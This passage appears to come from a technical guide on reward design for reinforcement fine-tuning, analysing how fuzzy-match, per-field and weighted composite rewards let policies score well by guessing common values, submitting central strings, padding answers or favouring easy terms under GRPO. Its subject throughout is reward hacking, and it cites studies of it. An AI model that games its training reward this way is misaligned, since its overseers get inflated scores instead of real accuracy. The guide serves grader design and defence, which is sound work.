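A policy can also collect near-miss credit for text that is the same in most references. Suppose a hospital's patient numbers all look like "PT-2019-0412", and only the last four digits vary, each at random. The prefix "PT-2019-" makes up 8 of the 12 characters, so any answer that starts with it and adds four digits scores at least two-thirds.

The choice of digits matters too. "PT-2019-0000" matches one more character for each zero in the reference, or 0.4 on average, so its average score is 8.4/12 = 0.70. Edit distance lets characters match in different positions as long as their order is the same, so four different digits have more ways to match. The digits in "PT-2019-0123" match 1.14 characters on average, which raises the score to 9.14/12 = 0.76. This makes "PT-2019-0123" a central string, one that is fairly close to most of the references,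 although it is exactly right for only one patient in 10,000.

The fixed answer averages 0.76, so a model that usually misreads one digit still earns more by reading the form, because one wrong digit scores 0.92. The fixed answer is more attractive when mistakes are larger. If the model finds the right number with probability p and otherwise copies an unrelated number that scores 0.3, reading earns p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is less than 0.76 when p is below about 66%. Any four different digits do as well as the fixed answer, so a model that invents a plausible patient number also averages 0.76, while one that answers "unknown" gets zero.

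A fixed template can also score highly with a key detail wrong. If the reference is "take 2 tablets twice daily with food", the stock answer "take 1 tablet twice daily with food" scores 0.96, although the number of tablets may be the only information the customer needs. OpenAI advises making tasks "guess-proof" so that lucky guesses don't earn high rewards, but under fuzzy matching even wrong guesses can earn them.

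The simplest fix is to remove whatever the references share before scoring. Comparing only the last four digits lowers the average score of "0123" to 0.29, and requiring an exact match lowers it to 0.0001. A customer can estimate the problem in advance by scoring every reference against every other one. The highest average for any reference is roughly what a constant answer can score. This kind of guess works when the references are merely similar, whereas guessing a frequent category requires one value to recur often.

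### What `pass_threshold` does

OpenAI's combined grader for names and emails sets `pass_threshold` to 0.9 for the name, but OpenAI's documentation indicates that a name scoring 0.85 still earns some credit. A customer could reasonably assume that it earns nothing.

In that example, OpenAI explains that answers with the wrong email score between 0 and 0.5, and those with the right email between 0.5 and 1, because the name's similarity score runs from 0 to 1. If the threshold turned the name's score into a pass or fail, the only possible totals would be 0, 0.5 and 1. OpenAI's API reference doesn't list `pass_threshold` as a field of a text-similarity grader inside a multigrader. The field belongs to the evaluation version of the grader, and *Class EvalTextSimilarityGrader*, in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, defines it as the lowest passing score. In a forum thread, *OpenAI eval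 API*, a developer who had misnamed the field found that every answer passed, even with a similarity below 0.5.

The threshold almost certainly labels evaluation results without changing the training reward, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. Microsoft's combined grader omits the threshold field.

A customer who wants a threshold has to put it in the reward. In OpenAI's formula field, `floor(name + 0.1)` returns 1 if the name scores at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise. In a Python grader, RapidFuzz's `score_cutoff` option sets every score below the cutoff to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a cutoff of 0.9, the answer "PT-2019-0123" earns credit only when at least three of its last four digits match the correct ones in order. This happens for about 1.4% of patient numbers, so the answer's average reward falls from 0.76 to about 0.01.

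But a threshold doesn't separate harmless errors from serious ones. At 0.9, "2019-03-15", "Joan Smith" and "beta-thalassemia minor" still pass, and so does Output A. Replacing one character in a string of n characters lowers the similarity by 1/n, so a string of ten or more characters passes even with one wrong digit. A higher cutoff rejects more of these errors, but it also rejects more misspelt names and leaves more groups in which every answer scores zero.

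### OpenAI's trial on clinical answers

OpenAI tried a fuzzy reward on a medical task in OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers. The model, o4-mini, read a description of a patient and had to answer a question about the case in a single phrase. OpenAI used 100 cases for training and 100 for testing. The reward was

$$R = 0.85 \cdot \text{token-set ratio} + 0.15 \cdot \text{exact match}$$

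Before training, o4-mini averaged about 0.58 on the training cases. Its answer "gallstone ileus" earned 0.82 because the reference had a space in "gall stone". "Hypopituitarism", a hormone deficiency, earned 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", a tumour. "Amygdala" earned 0.18 against "hippocampus", a different part of the brain, because the words share a few letters.

The reward stagnated during training, and OpenAI concluded that the signal wasn't rich enough for o4-mini to learn from. The scores suggest a more specific explanation, that differences in spelling and phrasing often outweighed differences in medical accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report that the model gamed this reward, but it could have done so by answering only "syndrome". That answer would earn 0.85, the maximum for any answer that isn't an exact match, whenever the reference contained the word.

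OpenAI then replaced the string comparison with a language model, GPT-4.1, which followed a scoring guide. The guide gave most credit for clinical meaning, but it also gave 0.15 for an exact match in wording and 0.15 for sharing part of a term. The policy padded its answers, writing "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and more instead of "aspirin". Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without a gain in clinical accuracy, a rise OpenAI attributes to inflated lexical similarity. The token-set ratio has the same weakness, since it gives full marks to any answer that contains all the words of the reference, whatever else it contains.

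The final grader gave clinical similarity 90% of the weight and edit distance 10%, and its instructions included examples of good and bad answers. On the test cases, the trained model averaged 0.72 under this grader, and the original o4-mini averaged 0.67. The same grader supplied both the reward and the test score, so medical experts would need to confirm the gain. OpenAI also describes the trained model's answers as more concise. The grader had to estimate edit distance itself, although a short Python function would compute it exactly. Its instructions give a lexical score of 0.83 for "beta-thalassemia major" and "minor", but the formula gives 0.91.

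### SWE-RL and the similarity of code patches

The best evidence in favour of rewarding textual closeness comes from software repair. In SWE-RL, published by Meta researchers in February 2025, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read a bug report and the relevant code, then wrote a patch. The reward was −1 if the output had the wrong format. Otherwise it was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch and the one human developers had accepted. The researchers measured similarity with Python's built-in sequence matcher, which normalises its score the same way as RapidFuzz's plain ratio but finds matches by looking for long shared blocks.

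This reward doesn't require running any code. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) points out that this makes it easier to train on a large history of real projects. Running the tests for thousands of old projects would require rebuilding each one's software environment.

The SWE-RL model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked real software issues. It generated many patches per issue and used tests to help choose one, so the result doesn't come from the reward alone. In a narrower comparison, models were given the files that needed changing and wrote one patch per issue. Training with the continuous similarity reward led to 34.8% of issues solved, compared with 29.0% for a version that rewarded only an exact copy of the human patch and 29.6% for supervised fine-tuning. On five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding,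 the SWE-RL model improved, while the supervised model got worse on average.

The all-or-nothing version was a weak baseline because its average reward stayed close to zero throughout training. Most bugs have many possible fixes, so the model hardly ever reproduced the human patch exactly. The comparison shows that partial credit for similarity works better than requiring an exact match, but not that it works better than checking whether the patch fixes the bug.

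A wrong line of code can score higher on text similarity than a correct one. Suppose the human patch contains `if age >= 65:`. The wrong line `if age <= 65:` has a plain ratio of 0.92, while the correct line `if not age < 65:` has 0.76. According to the survey, the SWE-RL reward may undervalue correct patches written in a different style.

One likely reason the reward still worked is that patches have no useful central string. Unlike patient numbers, which share a prefix, fixes for different bugs have little text in common, so a model is unlikely to come close to the human patch without finding the right place in the code. A patch also records only the changes, so copying the existing code earns nothing. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. No published study seems to report a policy gaming this reward.

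### From similar patches to working code

Later projects have mostly refined or replaced the SWE-RL reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared textual similarity with a language model's judgement of whether two patches do the same thing. Training generally improved code repair, and more so with the language model's judgement. Textual scores below 0.5 were unreliable, and adjusting the reward to account for this improved the results, but the same adjustment didn't help with the language model's scores. This fits the ibuprofen example, where the scrambled Output G scored 0.47 and the correct Output B scored 0.37. Much of a score that low comes from letters that any two English texts share.

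*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) scores repairs of security flaws by combining BLEU with comparisons of the code's structure and of how data moves through it. The structural score is the share of the reference patch's subtrees, small pieces of its grammatical structure, that also occur in the model's patch. This measures recall, so extra code doesn't lower the structural score. BLEU partly offsets this because it measures precision.

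Running tests on code avoids comparing it with a reference. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward for code repair mainly on running the code whenever tests are available, and on similarity for security repairs that can't be tested. Together AI trained its software agent DeepSWE by running code, with a separate runnable environment for each problem and a single reward for the outcome.

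Test-based rewards can also give partial credit. *BoostAPR* (2026) scores a patch on whether it applies to the code without errors and on the share of tests it passes, then subtracts a penalty for large edits. It uses these scores to train reward models that later guide the policy. Such a formula can give a high score to a patch that fixes nothing. If a bug breaks 2 of 20 tests and the score counts all 20, a patch that only adds a comment applies cleanly and passes 90% of the tests. Counting only the tests that failed before the patch would remove this credit, but a grader would still need the other tests to detect new bugs.

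A reward for passing every test also gives no credit for near misses on hard tasks, a common weakness of pass-or-fail grading that SWE-RL's similarity score eased. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds that if the tests cover too little of the intended behaviour, the policy may learn shortcuts that pass them without fixing the bug.

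## Guessing common values under per-field scoring

Business documents are more repetitive than code patches. If a wholesaler's suppliers mostly bill in euros, charge the standard tax rate and allow 30 days for payment, a model can get all three fields right without reading the invoice.

In structured extraction, a model receives a document and returns a record, which is a set of named fields with a value for each. The usual reward scores every field separately and takes a weighted average:

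$$R = \sum_j w_j s_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here s_j is the score of field j, from 0 to 1, and w_j is its weight. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026), a study of models that analyse listed property companies, uses this formula as its training reward and gives zero to any output that breaks the required format. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) weights all fields equally and compares text fields by their embeddings. The examples below use exact matches, because credit for near misses would only raise a guess's score.

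### The score of a constant record

Let b_j be the base rate of the commonest value in field j. A record that always contains the commonest values earns, on average,

$$\sum_j w_j b_j$$

This holds even if the fields are related, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The share of documents with every field right can't exceed the smallest b_j.

Suppose the wholesaler's invoices have five equally weighted fields:

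| Field | Commonest value | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | EUR | 0.90 |
| Payment terms | 30 days | 0.80 |
| Tax rate | 19% | 0.85 |
| Discount code | (blank) | 0.95 |
| Total | 49.00 | 0.01 |

The constant record scores 3.51/5, or 0.70, and is fully right on at most 1% of invoices. A second model reads only the total, which it gets right 60% of the time, and guesses the most common value for each of the other four fields. It scores 0.82. If the fields vary independently, 35% of its records are fully right. It gets the currency wrong on every invoice in Swiss francs. Reading every field correctly would add only 0.18 to its score, 0.08 from the totals it misreads and 0.10 from the uncommon values in the other four fields.

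A high field average with few complete records doesn't prove that a model is guessing. On *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting records from images, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 71.5% of fields exactly but only 11.4% of whole records. Some fields marked wrong had the right meaning in different words, and a single error makes even a long record count as wrong. Comparing the model with a constant record, which gives the same values for every input, is a more specific check. If the model scores no higher than the constant value in a field, it may not be reading that field.

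### Why training can stop at guessing

If a model reads a field with accuracy a_j instead of guessing it, its average reward changes by w_j(a_j − b_j). Reading the discount code therefore raises the reward only if accuracy is above 95%. A model that reads currencies with 85% accuracy lowers its average reward by 0.01 when it reads them instead of guessing. A model that reads printed currencies with 98% accuracy has no reason to guess, so the risk of guessing is greatest in fields that require deciphering handwriting or drawing an inference.

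The model also gets few chances to learn rare values. Suppose the other 10% of invoices are in Swiss francs, and the model writes "EUR" 99% of the time and "CHF" 1% of the time, regardless of the invoice. For an invoice in francs, a group of eight answers includes "CHF" only 7.7% of the time. In the other groups, all eight answers get the same currency score, so the currency can't affect their ranking. If the other fields also score the same, the update is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can still look stable when this happens.

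Nine out of ten of the model's "CHF" answers are on invoices in euros, where training makes "CHF" less likely. Unless the model connects "CHF" with something on the page, it mostly learns not to give that answer.

Training also reinforces correct guesses as if they were correct readings. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, separate the two. If a model reasons its way to the answer with probability p_r and otherwise guesses correctly with probability p_g, reasoning accounts for this share of its right answers:

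$$\frac{p_r}{p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g}$$

The chance that a guess is right, p_g, is about 1/4 for a multiple-choice question with four options, but 0.90 for the invoice currency. If a model reads the currency 20% of the time and otherwise writes "EUR", only 22% of its right answers come from reading.

The researchers also tried an alternative to GRPO that gives every right answer the same advantage, no matter how rare right answers were in its group. On a half-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by an average of 4.5 points on four tests with small sets of possible answers, but by only 0.2 points on four tests with open answers. This would be expected if GRPO's large advantages for rare successes often reward lucky guesses, though the experiment didn't measure guessing directly.

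### Credit for blank fields

A model can score well by leaving optional fields blank. If a form has 20 optional fields and each is blank on 95% of documents, an empty record scores 0.95 on average.

Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, found a related problem before training a model to transcribe document pages. Their reward adds up many terms, and terms with nothing to compare returned a fixed middle score, so an empty answer received a quarter of the summed score. They discovered this by scoring answers they had constructed for the purpose, and changed such terms to return zero. They also noticed that a penalty for unfinished tables could, on its own, make omitting a table score higher than cutting it short.

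In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract 19 fields from receipts. Many of these fields are legitimately blank, such as the departure city on a restaurant bill. A filled field scores up to 1 for matching the reference. A correct blank scores 0.3, a missed value scores 0, and an invented value scores −0.5. The researchers kept the credit for correct blanks low so that the model wouldn't learn to leave every field blank.

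Under GRPO, that low credit matters less than it seems. If a receipt has no departure city, every answer in the group earns either 0.3 for leaving the field blank or −0.5 for filling it. Only the difference of 0.8 matters, and it is close to the difference of 1 under plain matching. Suppose a model would copy the city correctly if the receipt had one. Filling the field then earns more on average than leaving it blank when the chance that the receipt has a city is above 44%, compared with 50% under plain matching. Without the penalty for invented values, the threshold would be 23%.

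The reward did lead the models to invent fewer values. In the 8-billion-parameter model, false positives for the invoice date fell from 410 to 128, overall precision rose from 0.832 to 0.879, and F1 rose from 0.774 to 0.795. The 4-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 0.813 to 0.869, but its F1 rose only from 0.772 to 0.779. If F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, its recall fell from about 0.74 to 0.71, so it became more precise partly by finding fewer values. After training, it missed 849 values and invented 248. Wang and colleagues don't report how many values it missed before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how many of the misses the reward caused.

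A 2-billion-parameter model did much worse, with F1 falling from 0.650 to 0.447. Its reward also dropped sharply during training, which points to instability rather than gaming.

### When a guess is the right answer

A model should use what it knows about common values when the document is unclear. If a coffee stain hides the currency, "EUR" is the best answer because it is right nine times out of ten. If the page instead shows a smudged symbol that is four times as likely to appear on an invoice in francs as on one in euros, the odds still favour euros by 9 to 4, and "EUR" has a 69% chance of being right. If the page plainly says "CHF", the evidence outweighs the base rate, and a model that writes "EUR" is ignoring the document.

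Customers can test for this by changing only the currency on a set of legible invoices and checking whether the model's answer changes. They can also measure accuracy separately on documents with uncommon values. Some cases are less clear because the evidence may be elsewhere on the page. Models in the receipt study often took an ambiguous "$" to mean US dollars, although the seller's address could have shown that it meant Canadian or Australian dollars.

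A hospital or an auditor may prefer a blank to even a reasonable guess. The grader then has to give a blank more credit than a wrong value, which plain matching doesn't do.

### What training runs have measured

Few published reports of training runs describe majority guessing, and the clearest examples involve classification rather than records with many fields. *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) trained a model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Training on the full, imbalanced dataset made the model favour negative predictions and substantially lowered its performance. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for correctly predicting a return, 0.25 for correctly predicting no return and 0 for a wrong prediction. The bias remained, and the model became worse at ranking patients by risk.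 The researchers instead balanced the training data by discarding negative cases.

Normalisation may explain why the uneven reward failed to help. All the answers sampled for one patient have the same true outcome. For a patient who did not return, the possible rewards are 0.25 and 0, which GRPO normalises to the same values as 1 and 0. The model's name, ETHOS-DAPO, suggests that the researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises rewards in the same way. If so, the lower reward would have had almost no effect on the updates, though this doesn't explain why the ranking got worse.

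*Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) trained a model to find and classify attempts to lure viewers of short videos into fraud. One class made up about 62% of events. When the reward multiplied the location score by the classification score, the model learned to locate events but assigned them to the most common class. Adding the two scores instead improved the balance between classes, but the model stopped getting better at locating events.

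Studies of document extraction provide less evidence about guessing. Godoy's reinforcement learning raised the average reward on 1,000 test tasks from 0.507 to 0.573, while the share of outputs in valid JSON, the required format, rose from 79.9% to 89.0%. Invalid output earns zero, so the average reward per valid output rose only from about 0.63 to 0.64, and nearly all of the gain came from better formatting. *MedRepBench* (2025) reports a 6% gain in average recall over five fields of medical reports, but training used the same average as the reward. Neither study reports the score for giving the same record for every document. That score is unlikely to be high on Godoy's varied tasks but could be on medical reports, where one of the fields marks results as abnormal.

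*SO-Bench* reports both field and whole-record accuracy. Its reward squares the share of matching fields, so on a five-field record the first correct field adds 0.04 and the fifth adds 0.36. This should favour fully correct records, but when the researchers applied the reward to a model already trained on 50,000 examples, field accuracy rose from 56.5% to 56.9% and whole-record accuracy fell from 7.1% to 6.9%. Both changes are too small to show a trade-off.

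No published experiment seems to compare a field average with a whole-record reward on the same documents. The nearest evidence comes from tool calls, where Qian and colleagues found that credit for each matching part worked better than all-or-nothing credit. *R1-RE* (2025), which extracts relations between people, places and other entities from text, rewards both individual entities and complete relations by adding their F1 scores together.

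### Repairs tried on the same invoice

OpenAI warns that datasets dominated by one label "invite the model to guess that label", and advises customers to balance the data or give rare cases more weight. The table applies these and other fixes to the two guessing models from the invoice example. It assumes that the fields vary independently and that a perfect record scores 1. The rows on value weights and balanced data also assume that each of the first four fields has only two possible values.

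| Reward or data | Constant record | Reads only the total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain field average | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Base rate subtracted, then rescaled | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Equal weight for common and rare values | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Only fields filled in the reference | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| F1 over filled fields | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| No credit unless the total is right | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| No credit unless the whole record is right | 0.01 | 0.35 |
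| Plain average on balanced data | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Subtracting 0.70 from every reward would change nothing under GRPO, so the second row corrects each field separately:

$$s_j' = \frac{s_j - b_j}{1 - b_j}$$

A constant guess now averages zero in every field, so this score is useful for reporting results. Using it as a reward distorts the weights, because dividing by 1 − b_j multiplies the discount code's weight by 20 and leaves the total's almost unchanged. The discount code then gets 47% of the combined weight and the total gets 2%. A model that reads every field with 90% accuracy scores only 0.15, barely more than the model that reads only the total, because guessing the discount code is more than 90% accurate.

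Giving rare values more weight works only if normalisation doesn't cancel the weight. Under GRPO, multiplying an answer's entire reward by a constant for its prompt has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the constant. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025), which gives more weight to prompts from rare subject areas, therefore drops that division. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of clinical risk prediction, multiplies the advantages instead. A weight on one field, such as the currency on an invoice, does have an effect, because it changes how much that field counts relative to the others. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) weights each whole example by its rarest label, which also raises the weight of any common labels in the same example.

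Large weights can encourage wrong answers on unclear documents. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that class weights change which prediction is best for a given belief. If a correct "CHF" gets nine times the reward of a correct "EUR", the model should write "CHF" whenever it thinks francs are more than 10% likely. On the smudged invoice, it would do so even though euros are more than twice as likely. In a supervised experiment, *TAP* (2026) gave two rare classes weights of 10 and 20, and the model identified no examples of either. The researchers blame training instability, and the result comes from a single run.

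Scoring only the fields that are filled in the reference stops rewarding the model for leaving fields blank, but it also stops penalising it for inventing a discount code when the reference has none. F1 over filled fields penalises both omissions and inventions, but it still rewards guessing "EUR", because that field is filled. *EAGER* (2026), which extracts events from text, supplements F1 with separate rewards aimed at missing, surplus and unsupported items.

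If the reward requires the right total, the constant record earns almost nothing. But a model that gets the total right still earns 0.90 on average by guessing the other four fields, so it has little more reason to read them than before. Requiring the whole record to be right makes every uncommon value matter, but it leaves many groups without a success.

Balancing the data gives the model more chances to learn rare values and doesn't depend on how the algorithm normalises rewards. But it needs enough documents with rare values. If only 500 of 10,000 invoices have a discount code, a balanced set can contain at most 1,000 invoices without repeats, and these may still be mostly in euros. The model may also learn the wrong base rates. If half the training invoices are in francs, a model will judge the smudged symbol to be francs with 80% confidence, when the true chance among the wholesaler's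 invoices is 31%. Customers should therefore test the model on documents in their natural proportions and report its accuracy on uncommon values separately.

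## Why training favours the easiest term of a weighted reward

Every field on an invoice tests the same skill, copying a value correctly, but many graders add up scores for different qualities. Such a composite reward usually has a primary term for the real task, such as answering correctly, and one or more auxiliary terms for properties like format, length or speed. Customers set their priorities through the weights, but a term with nine times the weight doesn't necessarily have nine times the influence on training. A weight only sets how much reward each success adds. The model's success rate on each term matters just as much, and GRPO's normalisation can cancel the weights altogether.

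### Nine times the weight and less reward

Suppose a hospital trains a model to calculate doses. The reward gives 0.9 for the correct dose and 0.1 for an answer that fits on one line, because staff will read it on a small screen. If the model writes out its calculation, it gets the dose right 10% of the time but always needs more than one line. If it writes only a number, the answer always fits on one line but is almost never right. Writing out the calculation earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and writing only a number earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so the policy that skips the calculation has the higher average reward.

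This is the same choice as between a safe answer and an attempt under partial credit, with weights setting the payments. If a model can pursue only one term at a time, the auxiliary term pays better when

$$w_A\, q > w_P\, p$$

where w_P and w_A are the weights of the primary and auxiliary terms, and p and q are the model's success rates when it pursues each one. In the example, calculating pays better only if it succeeds more than 11% of the time, so the same weights can favour calculating on easy prompts and guessing on hard ones.

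The comparison assumes that the model has to choose. If the hospital instead wanted the dose in a labelled field at the end of the answer, the model could write out the calculation, fill in the field and earn 0.19, so it would have no reason to stop calculating.

### How the easy term gets ahead

Average rewards show which policy scores best, but not how training reaches that policy. An easy term has several advantages during training, though each has exceptions.

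A model learns only from answers it samples, and it samples easy successes more often. If 10% of its answers are correct, 57% of groups of eight sampled answers contain a correct one. If half of its answers fit on one line, more than 99% of groups contain one that does.

A behaviour that easily satisfies a reward term can still be rare at the start of training. *Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Yushu Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Amazon, includes an auxiliary reward for giving a negative number as the final answer to a mathematics problem. Only 0.7% of the smaller starting model's answers were negative, so about 5% of groups of eight answers would contain one. The term is easy only in the sense that every negative answer earns the reward. A low starting rate delays such a behaviour, and a rate of zero blocks it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking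 in LLM Post-Training* that a trait can't spread if no available answer shows it.

Updates also depend on differences within a group. Soubki and colleagues describe the effect of one update on any trait, such as fitting on one line, with a formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can see in the answer itself, it reduces to

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

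Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if the update raises the probability of answers that show it, whatever the reason.

An easy term stops influencing training once the model always satisfies it, because it then cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But models seldom satisfy a term every time, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that a nearly perfect term keeps its influence as long as its scores still vary within groups. If 95% of answers fit on one line, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one that doesn't. When a group has one such answer and none gives the correct dose, the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get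 +0.38, so only length affects the update.

Learning the easy term harms the hard one only if the two compete. Keeping an answer to one line competes with writing out a calculation, but filling in a labelled field doesn't. Soubki and colleagues simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and rewarded only an answer's quality. Traits still became more common if they tended to occur in good answers, and less common if they tended to occur in bad ones. By the same process, rewarding the right format should raise accuracy if answers in that format are more often correct. Before training, a customer can check whether they are by sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing how often answers are correct when they satisfy the auxiliary term and when they don't.

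Finally, each update makes the favoured behaviour more frequent, which gives the next update more examples of it. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the approximate change in the probability π of a sampled token y:

$$\Delta \pi \approx \eta A\, \pi \left[(1-\pi)^2 + \sum_{j \ne y} \pi_j^2\right]$$

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage and π_j the probability of each other token. With only two possible tokens and an advantage of 1, a token with a probability of 0.5 gains 0.25η, while one with a probability of 0.01 gains 0.02η. The model also samples the rare token fifty times less often.

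This feedback helps whichever behaviour is already common, which may be the correct one. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a blog post by the research group Geodesic, a policy chooses between failing, an honest attempt with an average reward of 0.8 and a hack with a reward of 1.0. When the honest attempt and the hack started out equally likely, the policy came to favour the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest attempt first, but still switched to the hack with enough further training. When the updates came from small samples, luck in the first few steps also affected which behaviour the policy came to favour. Geodesic stresses that such toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

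Soubki and colleagues found something similar in a small language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but each prompt included a suggested answer. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying a suggestion takes no arithmetic, and in those runs it earned at least half the available reward. The Price equation closely described the change. A composite reward would include a term that rewards the easy behaviour directly.

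### How GRPO erases weights

Suppose a group of eight answers contains no correct dose, and four fit on one line. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the auxiliary weight is 0.1 or 0.5. As with small partial credits in a group of failures, the size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages when the group has only two reward values.

The weights matter when a group contains a correct answer. Suppose one answer is correct but takes more than one line, four are wrong but fit on one line, and three are wrong and longer. With equal weights, the correct answer and the one-line answers all get an advantage of +0.77. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for fitting on one line, the correct answer gets +2.61 and each one-line answer gets −0.22, so training discourages wrong one-line answers such as bare numbers.

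The overall effect therefore depends on how many groups contain a correct answer. The table adds up the advantages of each kind of answer over 100 groups of eight, assuming every group looks like one of these two examples. A larger total means a stronger push towards that kind of answer.

| Chance that an answer is correct | Weights (correct dose, one line) | Total for correct answers | Total for one-line answers |
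|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5, 0.5 | +44 | +349 |
| 10% | 0.9, 0.1 | +149 | +122 |
| 2% | 0.5, 0.5 | +12 | +386 |
| 2% | 0.9, 0.1 | +39 | +327 |

When 10% of answers are correct, changing the weights from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of correctness puts correct answers ahead. The same change barely matters when 2% are correct, because 85% of groups contain no correct answer and the weights have no effect in those groups. Changing the weights therefore does little on hard prompts, where the customer most needs it to work.

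*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes a related loss of information. With two answers and two pass/fail terms worth one point each, the answers' totals can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases. (The paper divides by G − 1 when calculating the standard deviation; dividing by G would give −1 and +1.) When the other answer fails both terms, an answer that satisfies both therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that satisfies only one. If there are three answers, and two satisfy only the first term while the third satisfies only the second, all three total 1 and the update is zero.

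Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives the pair with totals of 0 and 2 advantages twice as large as those of the pair with 0 and 1. But Liu and colleagues find that in larger groups it only slightly increases the number of distinct sets of advantages compared with GRPO. Unequal weights would also distinguish a correct answer from a one-line answer, provided that the group contains both. Because the collapse gives both kinds of success the same credit, it favours the easy term only when that term is satisfied more often.

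### Terms that vary more have more influence

Many auxiliary scores are continuous, such as a readability rating or a running time, and their scales may have little in common. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely GRPO's advantage follows each term of a sum. For very large groups, the correlation between term i and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

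where σ_i is the term's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. If the terms are unrelated, X_i is zero and the correlation is simply σ_i/σ. In their simulated example, two unrelated rewards have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage almost ignores the first reward.

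A customer's choice of units can accidentally change which output gets the higher reward. Suppose one translation scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for readability, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If the readability tool reports the same ratings out of ten instead of one, the second has the higher total, 5.5 to 3.8. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a single term can reverse which outputs GRPO and Dr. GRPO favour.

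A pass/fail term with weight w that a fraction p of answers satisfy has standard deviation w√(p(1−p)). This is largest at p = 1/2, so an auxiliary term has the most influence when about half the answers satisfy it. If format and correctness have equal weights and 10% of answers are correct, the format term varies more than the correctness term when half the answers satisfy the format, but less once 99% do.

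The formula seems to contradict the table above because it describes very large groups, which always contain some correct answers. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for format, a 2% chance of a correct dose and a 50% chance of a one-line answer, it gives correlations of 0.93 for correctness and 0.37 for format, so correctness should dominate. In a group of eight with no correct answers, however, correctness has a standard deviation of zero and the advantage depends only on format. The weights have more effect in larger groups, which are more likely to include a correct answer. At a 2% success rate, 27% of groups of 64 contain none, compared with 85% of groups of eight.

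### A model with two rewards and three kinds of answer

*Multi-Reward Hacking* combines these effects in a small mathematical model and proves which behaviour wins. There is one prompt and two pass/fail rewards, one primary and one auxiliary. The policy chooses among three kinds of answer, which in the dose example could be an unfinished answer, a bare number and a written-out calculation. Each kind has fixed chances of earning the rewards:

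| Kind of answer | Both rewards | One line only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare number | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Calculation | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

η is the chance that an answer satisfies both terms. In the model, this chance is the same for a bare number and a calculation. When a calculation doesn't satisfy both terms, ρ is the chance that it still gives the right dose. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, calculations are correct 91% of the time and bare numbers 10%.

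Theorem 1 covers any symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning that swapping the two scores leaves the total unchanged. The rule must also give a higher reward for satisfying one term than for satisfying neither, and at least as high a reward for both as for one. A plain average qualifies. By the theorem, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the bare number towards 1. This holds for any step size, any group of two or more answers, and any starting policy that gives each kind of answer some probability. It holds even if the policy begins by calculating almost every time and its calculations are right 99% of the time.

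The proof compares the two kinds of answer case by case. They are equally likely to earn both rewards, so those cases cancel out. In the remaining cases, the bare number always earns one reward, while the calculation earns one only with probability ρ. If f(1,0) is the payment for one success and f(0,0) the payment for none, the bare number's lead in average reward is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\left[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\right]$$

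With a plain average and the values above, the bare number earns 0.55 and the calculation 0.505.

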